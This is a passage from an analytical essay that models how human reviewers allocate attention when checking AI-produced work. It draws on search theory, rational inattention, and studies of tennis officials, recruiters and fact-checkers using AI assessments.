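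| Part | Time if 4 min available | Errors found | Time if 10 min available | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | 0.7 min | 49% | 0.9 min | 60% |
| Table | 3.3 min | 49% | 4.6 min | 60% |
| Code | 0 min | 0% | 4.5 min | 20% |

A reviewer with four minutes should skip the part that accounts for 20 of the 32 units of expected loss, though this might look careless to someone who saw only the log. The best ten-minute plan includes everything in the best four-minute plan, so a reviewer who starts with the four-minute plan doesn't need to know when they'll be interrupted.

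The ten-minute plan reduces the expected loss by 11.2 units. The reviewer in the log, who spent seven minutes on the summary and three on the table, would have reduced it by only 6.5. The exact division matters less than avoiding such extremes. An even split reduces the loss by 9.9, and dividing the time in proportion to expected loss reduces it by 10.9. Braga gives a similar example, in which four areas of sea have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of containing the target. Searching only the most likely area finds it 35% of the time, and an even split finds it 39% of the time. Dividing the effort among the three most likely areas in proportion to their probabilities finds it 45% of the time, and the exact solution improves on that by less than one percentage point.

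At the end of the ten minutes λ is 0.8, so an eleventh minute would save slightly less than 0.8 units. If a unit is worth a minute of the reviewer's time, the reviewer should have stopped after 4.2 minutes, without opening the code. Whether anyone should check the code therefore depends on how the organisation values reviewers' time and on how easy the code is to check. If the AI supplied good tests that cut κ for the code from 20 minutes to 5, the reviewer should spend 6.4 of the ten minutes on the code. They would then find 72% of the code's errors instead of 20%, and the total saving would rise from 11.2 units to 19.9.

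Real documents differ from the model in a few ways. For example, opening an unfamiliar code file takes time before any search can begin. If that takes two minutes, the reviewer in the example does slightly better to skip the code and spend all ten minutes on the summary and table, which would save 9.7 units. Opening the code would leave eight minutes for searching all three parts, which would save 9.6.

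Errors in different parts are also related. A wrong figure in the code will usually produce a wrong figure in the table, so a reviewer who finds an error in the table should become more suspicious of the code and reallocate the remaining time.

Some errors are inconsistencies between parts of an output. If sales fell according to the summary but rose according to the table, a reviewer could read each part closely and find nothing odd in either. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' assessments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

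### Choosing which draft to read

An AI can easily produce several drafts of the same report, and a reviewer then has to decide which to read and when to stop. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in 1979 for someone who knows roughly how good each option might be but must pay to find out. Each draft has an uncertain value X and costs k to read. Its reservation value z is the solution of

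$$E[\max(X-z,\,0)] = k$$

An unread draft's reservation value is the value a draft already in hand must have for the reviewer to be indifferent between stopping with it and reading the unread one. Weitzman's rule is to read drafts in descending order of reservation value and stop when the best draft so far is worth more than the reservation value of every unread one.

Suppose draft A is worth 10 with probability 0.5, draft B is worth 20 with probability 0.2, and each is otherwise worth nothing. Reading either one reduces the reviewer's net gain by 1. For A, 0.5 × (10 − z) = 1, so z = 8. For B, 0.2 × (20 − z) = 1, so z = 15. The reviewer should read B first because its z is higher, even though its average value is lower (4, compared with 5 for A).

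If B is worth 20, the reviewer can stop, because A can't beat it. A reviewer who starts with A always has reason to read B too, even if A is good. Reading B first gives an expected payoff of 6.2, compared with 6.0 for reading A first. The difference comes from not having to read A in the one case in five when B is good.

The rule assumes that the drafts' values are independent, but drafts written by the same AI may share the same mistake. It also assumes that the reviewer can't accept a draft without reading it. Without that restriction, a reviewer in this example who had read B and found it worthless should take A unread, since reading A would lower their net gain by 1 and they would still have nothing better to choose.

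With hundreds of drafts, the reviewer can't estimate each one's value in advance, but a quick scan may show which deserve a full reading. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, calculates how much this can help when someone scans K items and can check only B of them. If a fraction p of the items are worth checking and each scan provides J bits of information about whether an item is one of them, the share of useful items among those checked is at most about

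$$p + 0.59\sqrt{JK/B}$$

Suppose 5% of 400 drafts are worth a full reading and the reviewer has time to read ten per session. Choosing at random, they would read an average of 0.5 such drafts per session. A scan that provides only 0.001 bits per draft (a fair coin toss provides one bit) could raise that to at most 1.7, and scanning 800 drafts could raise it to at most 2.2. If few drafts stand out in the scan, scanning more drafts helps much less.

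### Whether to use the AI at all

The models so far assume that the reviewer already has an output to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also models the earlier choice of whether to delegate the task to an AI. A worker can do the task alone, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking.

In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who finds an error in the AI's output redoes the task, again succeeding 75% of the time. If checking finds a share φ of the AI's errors, delegation succeeds with probability

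$$0.65 + 0.35\,\varphi \times 0.75$$

The share φ rises with the effort the worker puts into checking, with diminishing returns, and rises faster for skilled checkers. The worker's payoff is 8 for success and −6 for failure. Doing the task alone subtracts between 0 and 5 from that payoff, depending on how fast the worker is, and the AI's work subtracts nothing.

The worker's expected payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so it is highest at one end of the range. A worker who chooses well therefore either always delegates or never does, and a small change in circumstances can switch them from one to the other.

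In one example, a worker is so poor at checking that it isn't worth the effort. Delegating lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which reduces the worker's expected payoff by 0.10 × 14 = 1.4. If doing the task alone takes effort valued at 1.35, the worker does it alone and succeeds 75% of the time. If the effort is valued at 1.45, the worker hands everything to the AI, checks nothing and succeeds 65% of the time. The employer would much prefer the first outcome, because it gains 26 from a success compared with a failure and bears only 30% of the worker's effort.

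A better AI can lower the overall success rate. Suppose doing the task alone has a cost of 1.0 for the same poor checker, who therefore does it alone when the AI's success rate is 65%. If the AI's rate rises to 70%, delegating loses only 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 in success, so the checker switches to the AI without checking its work, and the overall success rate falls from 75% to 70%. In *Counting the Bandages*, under the exponential law, a better AI at worst left missed errors unchanged. Here failures rise because the AI's work replaces the checker's own, which was better.

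Better checking skills can also lower the success rate within a narrow range of skill. By the example's formulas, a fast worker whose skill is just below a threshold works alone and succeeds 75% of the time. A worker just above it delegates to the AI, puts in about three quarters of the maximum checking effort, finds only 35% of the AI's errors and succeeds 74% of the time. As skill rises further, delegating with checks soon has a higher success rate than working alone.

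Huang and colleagues use these switches to explain why accountability sometimes fails suddenly. The explanation works better for some switches than others. Moving from working alone to delegating is abrupt in the model, but a worker who already delegates increases their checking gradually from zero as their skill improves. They also show that the switch to delegation becomes gradual if heavy reliance on the AI carries an extra, rising penalty. Since workers differ, they would switch at different times, so a manager might see only a slow decline across a team.

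To show how data could supply the model's parameters, the paper uses records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician got 17 cases entirely right and the AI got 14. With the AI's help, the clinician got 15. The paper infers from these figures that the clinician detects 9% of the AI's errors, an estimate that rests on the one-case difference between 14 and 15. It presents the estimate as an illustration, not a test of the model.

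The paper also considers paying workers for checking as well as for results. In the model, this leads a wider range of workers to check, because it compensates them for the effort. It would work less well in practice if the employer measured effort only by how long a document was open.

### What the search model leaves out

These models describe reviewers who put their time where it does the most good. Real reviewers' attention also depends on what stands out, what comes first, how tired they are and what they're used to doing.

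Khojah and colleagues' participants may have spent extra time on code labelled as AI-written because the label was salient, but the search model also predicts this if they thought such code was more likely to contain errors. The people who checked the computer-use agent's arithmetic and overlooked its other mistakes are a similar case. Arithmetic is quick to check, so a reviewer following the model might well start there, but it would be a mistake to stop there or to keep rechecking sums after this has become less likely to find errors.

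Choosing some checks at random keeps the reviewer from looking only at what stands out or where the AI steers them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone checks a conference schedule with J requirements by picking one at random. If the schedule breaks any of them, the check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a violation, whatever the AI says in the schedule's defence. With 20 requirements and one violation, ten random checks, each drawn from all 20, find the violation 40% of the time. The drawback is more false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly fails 2% of the requirements they check, ten checks will reject a correct schedule 18% of the time.

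**Reading order.** If the division of time is fixed, reading order doesn't change the model's result. But someone who reads from the top may run out of time. In the running example, a reviewer might spend three minutes on the summary, until they have a 95% chance of finding any error in it, and the remaining seven on the table. That would leave no time for the code and save 9.4 units of expected loss instead of 11.2. Earlier tasks may also affect how carefully people check later ones, though the evidence from Dissanayake and colleagues' coding-agent study is weak, based on a small comparison of task orders.

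**Fatigue.** Under the exponential law, a reviewer is as likely to find a remaining error in the fortieth minute as in the first. If tiredness halves the rate of finding errors every ten minutes, a reviewer with κ = 5 at the start finds 76% of errors in ten minutes instead of 86%, and never finds more than 94% without a break. Zhang and colleagues allow for fatigue by limiting the number of checks in a review, but they assume the limit instead of measuring it. The closest human evidence is Anthropic's study of permission prompts, in which testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on.

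That decline may come mostly from habit rather than tiredness. After approving dozens of harmless commands, a tester may have stopped reading them. Some of Salerno and colleagues' respondents reported growing careless, which fits habit but also fits reasonable learning, since a reviewer who sees many clean outputs should lower their estimate of the error rate and check less. An experiment could separate these three explanations. A tired reviewer should improve after a break. A reviewer who has learned from experience should check more once told that the AI has got worse, whereas one acting on habit would probably keep approving.

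## Modelling attention and verdict as one choice

In the search models, a reviewer always rejects the output if they find an error and accepts it otherwise. Real reviewers sometimes reject work on suspicion or approve it despite unresolved doubts. The economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention allows for this by treating the checking and the verdict as a single choice. The reviewer chooses how closely their verdicts will match the truth, and a closer match takes more effort.

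### The price of information

Let X stand for the truth about an output (good or bad) and V for the verdict (accept or reject). The reviewer maximises

$$E[U(V,X)] - \theta\, I(X;V)$$

The first term is the expected payoff from the verdicts. In the second, I(X;V) is the mutual information between the truth and the verdict, and θ (theta) is the amount deducted for each unit of that information. This amount is larger for a tired reviewer or a badly laid out document.

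Mutual information measures how much someone could learn about the truth by hearing the verdict:

$$I(X;V) = \sum_{x,v} P(x,v)\,\log\frac{P(x,v)}{P(x)\,P(v)}$$

Here P(x,v) is the share of outputs with truth x and verdict v. If the reviewer gives verdicts without looking at the outputs, truth and verdict are independent, so P(x,v) equals P(x)P(v). Every logarithm is then zero, and so is the mutual information. Natural logarithms give the information in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

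Mutual information also equals the average fall in the reviewer's uncertainty, measured by entropy, −ΣP log P. If 80% of outputs are good, the reviewer starts with 0.50 nats of uncertainty. Always giving the right verdict would require removing all of it, at a cost of 0.25 when θ = 0.5. Economists call an attention cost calculated this way the Shannon cost.

The formula penalises only the information reflected in the verdict, although a reviewer may notice much else. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* shows that a reviewer who chooses optimally never gathers more information than that. For example, a reviewer who would send the report back whether the growth figure was wrong by one point or by ten has no reason to find out how large the error is.

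### The tilted logit rule

Write *a* for the share of all outputs that the reviewer accepts. Suppose the reviewer considers accepting slightly more of the outputs whose truth is x. For each extra acceptance, the payoff changes by U(accept, x) − U(reject, x), and the cost of information changes by

$$\theta\left[\log\frac{P(\text{accept}\mid x)}{a} - \log\frac{P(\text{reject}\mid x)}{1-a}\right]$$

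At the best policy the two changes are equal, since otherwise a small adjustment would help. Rearranging gives Matějka and McKay's result:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept}\mid x)}{P(\text{reject}\mid x)} = \log\frac{a}{1-a} + \frac{U(\text{accept},x)-U(\text{reject},x)}{\theta}$$

The last term is the ordinary logit rule, with θ setting the scale. Small differences in payoff nearly determine the verdict when information takes little effort to get, but hardly matter when it takes a lot. The other term is a tilt towards whichever verdict the reviewer gives more often. It is the same for good and bad outputs, so it represents what the reviewer expected before looking. If the reviewer accepts half of all outputs, the tilt is zero, leaving only the ordinary logit rule.

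The tilt isn't a fixed habit. It depends on the payoffs, the price of information and the prior, so it changes when the AI improves. (The rule also covers a choice between two answers, with a tilt towards the one that seemed better at first sight.)

The randomness here represents mistakes that the reviewer could have reduced by looking harder, rather than influences hidden from the observer.

Debreu's objection to the logit rule doesn't apply to the tilted version. If a permission prompt has one "approve" button and one "reject" button, and a reviewer chooses each half the time, the ordinary rule predicts that adding a second approve button with exactly the same effect would raise approvals to two thirds. The tilted rule predicts that approvals would stay at one half, because a rationally inattentive reviewer ignores the duplicate.

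### A worked example

Suppose a right verdict is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and θ = 0.5. To use the rule we need *a*, which must agree with the acceptance rates for good and bad outputs that the rule itself produces. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in the electronic companion to *Human and Machine* (2024), solve this for the same payoffs. If *g* is the prior probability that the output is good and *k* is exp(1/θ), their solution simplifies to

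$$a = \frac{g(1+k)-1}{k-1}$$

With θ = 0.5, *k* is 7.39. For *g* = 0.8 the formula gives *a* = 0.894, so the tilt is log(0.894/0.106), or 2.13. A good output adds 1/0.5 = 2 to this, for log-odds of 4.13 and a 98.4% chance of acceptance. A bad output subtracts 2, which leaves log-odds of 0.13 and a 53% chance of acceptance. The reviewer therefore catches 47% of bad outputs and rejects 1.6% of good ones.

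Of the outputs this reviewer accepts, 88.1% are good, compared with 11.9% of those they reject. These two figures depend only on θ and the payoffs, and the reviewer checks an output only when their initial confidence that it is good lies between them. A reviewer who starts out more than 88.1% sure accepts the output unread, because any check worth the effort would still lead them to accept it. One who starts out less than 11.9% sure rejects it unread.

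| Prior that the output is good | Accepted | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs accepted, per 1,000 reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 50% | 88% | 11.9% | 60 |
| 0.70 | 76% | 70% | 4.0% | 91 |
| 0.80 | 89% | 47% | 1.6% | 107 |
| 0.85 | 96% | 24% | 0.6% | 114 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50 |

As the AI improves from 50% good outputs to 88%, the number of bad outputs that get through doubles. The reviewer always accepts at the same level of confidence, so 11.9% of accepted outputs are bad throughout, but the reviewer accepts more outputs. Under the exponential search law, a better AI left the number of missed errors constant as long as the reviewer still checked. In this model, a better AI increases missed errors, even though the reviewer knows exactly how good the AI is and loses nothing by their own standards.

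By those standards the review is also hardly worth doing. At *g* = 0.8, accepting everything unread is worth 0.80. The best review is worth 0.881 in right verdicts minus 0.068 for information, or 0.813. A perfect review would be worth only 0.75. If the penalty for information were slightly higher, or the reviewer trusted the AI slightly more, the reviewer would stop checking. If the reviewer believes the AI is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 80%, they accept everything, and 200 bad outputs per 1,000 get through instead of 107.

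Higher stakes change this a great deal. If the reviewer gets 0 for sending a report back, +1 for approving a correct one and −3 for approving one with an error, and θ stays the same, they check whenever the prior probability that the report is correct lies between 13.5% and 99.8%. With a prior of 80%, they catch 99% of faulty reports and wrongly return 3.9% of correct ones. Multiplying all the payoffs and θ by the same number would not change the reviewer's behaviour, so an analyst can estimate only the ratio of the payoffs to θ from verdicts.

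Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), who review the theory in *Rational Inattention*, expect it to work best for repeated decisions where plenty of information is available, because people have had time to learn what is worth looking at. They don't expect it to describe quick, unfamiliar decisions. It should therefore describe someone who approves similar reports every day better than someone facing a new kind of error. Like the search models, the theory doesn't separate examination from recognition.

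### When a machine checks part of the output first

Many review systems give the reviewer some help, such as an automated test that covers part of the output. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt model this with a rationally inattentive person and a machine whose information is accurate, takes no effort to absorb and is sometimes incomplete. In their model, the machine always raises overall accuracy, but it can make some kinds of error, such as false positives, more common. It can also lead the person to work harder when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

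A numerical example shows how all three results can occur. Suppose the task is hard and only 30% of outputs are good. A machine checks the data behind each output and correctly finds that 40% of outputs rest on faulty data, so the reviewer rejects those outputs without reading them. Half of the remaining 60% are good. The payoffs are 1 and 0 as before, and the price of information is 0.5 for an unhurried reviewer and 1.25 for a hurried one.

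| | Unhurried, alone | Unhurried, with machine | Hurried, alone | Hurried, with machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right verdicts | 88% | 93% | 70% | 81% |
| Bad outputs accepted, per 1,000 | 28 | 36 | 0 | 93 |
| Good outputs rejected, per 1,000 | 91 | 36 | 300 | 93 |
| Information acquired per output (nats) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |

The unhurried reviewer accepts more bad outputs with the machine's help, because an output that has passed the data check no longer looks suspicious. This reviewer also spends less effort. The hurried reviewer, working alone, does best by rejecting everything unread. Once the machine has removed the outputs that fail the check, the rest are uncertain enough to be worth reading, so this reviewer's effort rises from zero.

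In both cases, an organisation that cares mainly about bad outputs getting through would be worse off with the machine, even though overall accuracy improves. The accuracy gain is also less certain outside the model, where the machine may be wrong, as Magentic-UI's green ticks sometimes were, or the reviewer may misunderstand what the machine covers.

### Testing the model

Ordinary records of choices can't test a theory of attention. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, cites Block and Marschak's 1960 point that someone who sometimes picks one object and sometimes another may find them hard to tell apart or almost equally desirable. To separate these explanations, Caplin recommends recording how often people choose each action in each true state of the world. For review, that means the acceptance rates for good and bad outputs, which an organisation can get from randomly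 chosen independent checks.

Caplin and Dean proved in 2015 that, with such data and known payoffs, two conditions determine whether someone could be choosing their attention optimally under *some* cost of information. Their proof does not assume the Shannon cost.

- *No improving action switches.* People should make the best use of what they have learned. If 60% of the outputs a reviewer accepts are bad, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the reviewer would do better to reject all of those outputs, so their choices fail the condition.
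- *No improving attention cycles.* People should put their attention where it pays. If a reviewer is more accurate on trivial notes than on equally difficult contracts, swapping the attention between them would raise the total payoff at no extra cost.

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) applies both conditions to an experiment by Dean and Neligh. Participants saw 100 balls, some red and some blue, and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer raised their chance of winning a cash prize by 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points. Across all participants, 67% of answers were correct when the reward was 5 points and 71% when it was 40.

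Participants pass the first condition because, whichever number they gave, their answers were right more often than wrong. They also pass the second, because swapping their attention between the two reward levels would have lowered their earnings. Across one question at each level, they earned 5 × 0.67 + 40 × 0.71 = 31.75 points, and after the swap they would have earned 5 × 0.71 + 40 × 0.67 = 30.35.

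A stricter condition tests a rival theory, in which people have a fixed capacity for attention and always use all of it. Under that theory, a participant who could reach 71% accuracy for a reward of 40 points could also have reached it for 5. That would have raised their earnings on the 5-point question from about 3.34 points to 3.55, so a fixed capacity can't explain why they stopped at 67%. Their choice can be explained if attention takes effort, because the extra accuracy wasn't worth the effort for the smaller reward.

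The advice for anyone managing reviewers depends on whether reviewers can increase their attention with effort or have a fixed capacity for it. If they can increase it, raising the stakes should make them check more. If their capacity is fixed, raising the stakes for one part of a report can only draw attention away from another.

A price on attention fits better than a fixed capacity in most of the experiments that Caplin and colleagues re-examined. They reject a fixed capacity for the ball-colour task, for counting balls and for judging which shape appears most often. They can't reject it for judging angles, where accuracy hardly changed with the reward. They also can't reject it for finding correct equations, but participants in that task were already more than 80% accurate at low rewards and faced only two reward levels. The shape task supports a price less clearly than the other rejections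 do, because its pooled choices also narrowly break the condition on attention cycles.

With some errors, as in the angle task, a reviewer who has looked properly may gain little from looking longer. For those errors, better tools or training would help more than a bonus. All of these tasks take much less time than reviewing a report, and the researchers set the payoffs themselves, whereas an organisation usually has to guess what its reviewers gain or lose from each verdict.

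### Errors that look alike

The conditions just described allow any cost of information. The Shannon cost makes much sharper predictions, and some of them look wrong.

The main objection to the Shannon cost is that it ignores how alike two states look. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that telling 49 red balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the Shannon cost is the same in both cases, because the uncertainty to remove is the same. By this measure, a reviewer of the AI-written report would find it no harder to notice growth of 12% where 8% was correct than to notice growth of 800%.

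The predictions fail badly in the ball-colour experiment. With two equally likely answers the tilt is zero, so the log-odds of a correct answer should be proportional to the reward. At 5 points, 67% of answers were correct, which gives log-odds of 0.71. At 40 points the log-odds should be eight times as large, which would make 99.7% of answers correct, but only 71% were. Even at 95 points, only 75% were correct. Pooling people who differ in how hard they find it to gather information would flatten the response somewhat, but only an extreme spread would flatten it this much.

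In a 1977 experiment by Shaw and Shaw, which Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, people also made more errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place. Under the Shannon cost, the error rate would not have depended on how likely the location was. Reviewers presumably have the same weakness, which matters because an AI's errors may not appear where a person's would.

Defenders reply that the Shannon cost suits some kinds of information better than others. It is proportional to the number of symbols a person would have to read in the most efficient encoding of the message. Counting balls on a screen is very different from reading such a message. Asking a well-informed colleague which colour is more common is close to it, and the answer is equally easy to understand whether the numbers are 49 and 51 or 10 and 90. By the same argument, the model should describe a reviewer better if the interface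 displays "stated growth 12%, recalculated growth 8%" than if the reviewer has to recalculate the growth from a table.

Economists have also proposed other costs. Maćkowiak and colleagues mention work by Hébert and Woodford and by Morris and Strack that connects the cost of information to sequential sampling, in which a person gathers evidence a little at a time until they're sure enough to decide. Similar options take longer to tell apart in such a process. If each glance at the screen gives an estimate with the same random error, the number of glances needed for a given level of confidence is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of 2 balls takes 1,600 times as many glances as a gap of 80.

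To choose among these costs, an analyst needs to see how verdicts change when the AI's error rate or the stakes change. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for any one prior, a suitable information cost can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model in which people pick the option with the highest utility plus random noise. A good fit to verdicts collected at a single error rate is therefore no evidence for the Shannon cost. A simpler repair is to estimate a separate price of information for each kind of error. This keeps the tilted logit, but the model can no longer predict how hard a new kind of error will be to spot.

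### Tennis officials under review by a machine

Professional tennis provides the kind of data Caplin recommends, although in tennis the machine reviews the people. Line judges call each ball in or out. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system with a reported average error of 3.6 mm, decide it in front of the crowd. Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed whether or not anyone challenged the call, including at some tournaments before challenges began. Researchers can therefore see the officials' mistakes with and without review.

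*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares 109 men's singles matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the challenger normally wins the point. But a mistaken "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision too. Officials who wanted to avoid trouble would therefore call more close balls "in".

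The November 2026 version estimates that, with review, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from a base of about 25% for balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Overall accuracy within 100 mm of the line may have improved slightly, as the error rate fell by 1.1 points, but the standard error was 0.8.

Rational inattention can produce this pattern. In the earlier example, with payoffs of 1 and 0 and θ = 0.5, officials would get 11.9% of balls wrong on each side of the line if half of the close balls were in. If the payoff for correctly calling an "in" ball rises to 1.5, officials wrongly call 3.9% of "in" balls out and 14.3% of "out" balls in. The higher stakes change how officials decide doubtful cases, but they also make attention more worthwhile, so the total error rate falls from 11.9% to 9.1%.

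Earlier versions of the study centred on this theory. The February 2024 abstract of *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* reported a lower overall mistake rate and described it as consistent with rational inattention, given the psychological cost of being overruled. In a later version with the same title, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues used a structural model to estimate that cost. The 2026 version makes the change in the kinds of mistake its main result, describes the evidence on overall accuracy more cautiously, and replaces the estimate of psychological cost with a calculation of what review is worth to an organisation.

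Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?*, an account of an earlier version of the paper, reported that mistakes on close serves rose by 22.9%. The 2026 version still reports that increase, equal to 7.3 percentage points, for serves within 20 mm of the line. Paying more attention may not help much on serves, which average 150 km/h, compared with 83 km/h for other shots. On the slower shots, the error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Speed isn't the whole explanation, though, because the error rate also fell for serves landing 20 to 100 mm from the line.

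The study can't show that officials' fear of being overruled caused the change, because tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye at random. When Almog and colleagues compare only events observed both with and without review, the shift between the two kinds of mistake shrinks from 14.5 points to 10.2 and is no longer statistically significant. Changes within matches offer some support for the fear explanation. The share of later close balls that officials called in was 11.5 points higher after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call than after it upheld one. Officials may have been avoiding embarrassment, but they may also have learned that they were calling too many balls out.

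Whatever the cause, organisations that audit their reviewers could create a similar imbalance. If auditors recheck only approved outputs, reviewers can get into trouble only for wrong approvals, so they have a reason to reject more good work.

Officials' response to being reviewed can change whether auditing is worth paying for. Almog and colleagues use a charge of $50,000 for a week of Hawk-Eye on one court and assume 625 close calls in that time. Suppose an uncorrected "out" mistake costs the organisers $400, an uncorrected "in" mistake costs $4,000, and correcting either costs nothing. If officials kept making calls as they had before review, the system would pay for itself, because it breaks even when an uncorrected "out" mistake costs $386. With the calls they actually made under review, the break-even figure is $435, so the system loses money.

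## How checking responds to AI accuracy, stakes and pay

The search model and rational inattention both predict that reviewers will check less as an AI improves and more as the stakes rise. As long as reviewers still check, a better AI leaves the number of missed errors unchanged under the search model's exponential law but can raise it under rational inattention. To test these predictions on people, researchers have to control the AI's accuracy, know the right answers and record how much people check.

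### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In an early experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each of them 44 applications for a software job. The recruiters decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from the records of people who had taken an OECD test of adult skills, so the right answers were known.

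One group of recruiters worked without AI. The other three received recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and their instructions gave the accuracy rate. All recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each. The results cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. In the table, the figure for each group with AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's AI.

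| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 20 s | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 s | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 s | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 s | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better of the two imperfect AIs made recruiters less attentive and less accurate, but the evidence on accuracy is weak. Recruiters with the weaker AI were correct only one percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Their advantage was clearer on a second measure, which also accounts for how confident recruiters were, but only at p ≈ 0.05.

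The difference in time is much clearer, but "falling asleep" describes it poorly, because recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer. They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about what they had already seen.

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Overruling good advice reduced their accuracy the most. Even the recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong overruled it in 15% of cases.

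Since every decision was a yes or a no, these figures also imply that the recruiters corrected about half of the errors made by the 85% AI and about 95% of those made by the 75% AI. I would not put much weight on the second number, since people who got only 72% of decisions right unaided are unlikely to have caught nearly all the AI's mistakes.

 The recorded rate of following the weaker AI may therefore be too low.

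As the models predict, recruiters spent less time when the AI was right 85% of the time than when it was right 75%. They didn't spend even less time when it was nearly perfect, perhaps because 19 seconds is about how long it takes to read an application and answer. About a quarter of decisions were wrong with either imperfect AI, which resembles the constant number of missed errors under the exponential law. But reviewers in that model never reject correct work, and these recruiters often did.

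### Predicting accuracy without a model of attention

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measure how people respond to an AI without addressing why. Suppose an AI gives each statement a calibrated probability x of being true, so that 70% of the statements rated 0.7 are true. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly.

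The approach assumes that x is all that matters about the AI's message. This requires that a person told "0.7" does as well, on average, as one told that the AI's assessment is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. If this assumption holds, a designer can calculate any policy's accuracy by averaging V.

For example, V was about 0.73 at x = 0.24 and 0.79 at x = 0.81 in their experiment. Suppose the AI gives half of all statements the first assessment and half the second. People who see the assessments will be right 76% of the time. If the designer hides them and says only that 52.5% of statements are true, people will be right about 63% of the time, which is V(0.525). If the AI decides alone, it will be right on 76% of the first half and 81% of the second, or 78.5% overall. The designer should therefore let the AI decide.

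To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to each check 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw an assessment from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time (July 2024), and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of earning another $20. The figures here are from the paper's August 2026 version.

Overall, participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. At x = 0.5, where the AI is no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI.

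With the Shannon cost and equal payoffs, rational inattention predicts that a reviewer who checks always stops at the same level of confidence, so V should be flat over a middle range of x. Outside that range, the reviewer should follow the AI without checking, and V should equal the AI's own accuracy. If V is 62% at x = 0.5, the flat range should run from x = 0.38 to x = 0.62. These predictions are within about three points of the values at x = 0.24, 0.57 and 0.81. However, participants overruled the AI's confident assessments often enough to do worse than the AI, which the model rules out.

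### Why less effort cost little accuracy

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. So people check less when an AI seems more reliable, and they adjust how much they check from one statement to the next.

A second experiment, in September 2024, showed the AI's assessment for some statements but not others. Showing the assessment cut the average time from 48.3 seconds to 44.6, and cut it by 7 seconds for statements rated above 0.75. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how often participants would have been right using only what they had found out themselves. Showing the assessment lowered this estimate by 0.1 percentage points overall, by 0.3 points for statements rated above 0.75, and by 2.7 points, the largest fall, for the few statements rated below 0.25.

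Participants would evidently have found very little in the time they saved, as expected if returns to checking diminish. However, the estimate assumes that time, clicks on the search link and self-reported use of other sources capture every aspect of effort that matters. If people also read less carefully in the same time, the loss would be larger.

A bigger problem was how participants weighed their own findings. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Giving their own findings the right weight would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for giving the AI's assessment the right weight. The search model leaves out this mistake because it assumes that a reviewer who finds an error knows it's an error. Professional reviewers may be different. Agarwal and colleagues note that in an earlier study, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and were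 not overconfident.

### How well V predicted new policies

The second experiment also tested V on policies not shown in the first. Each participant checked eight statements under each of five policies. Under the "traffic light" policy, participants saw one of three probabilities (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) instead of the exact assessment.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
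| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see its assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without its assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

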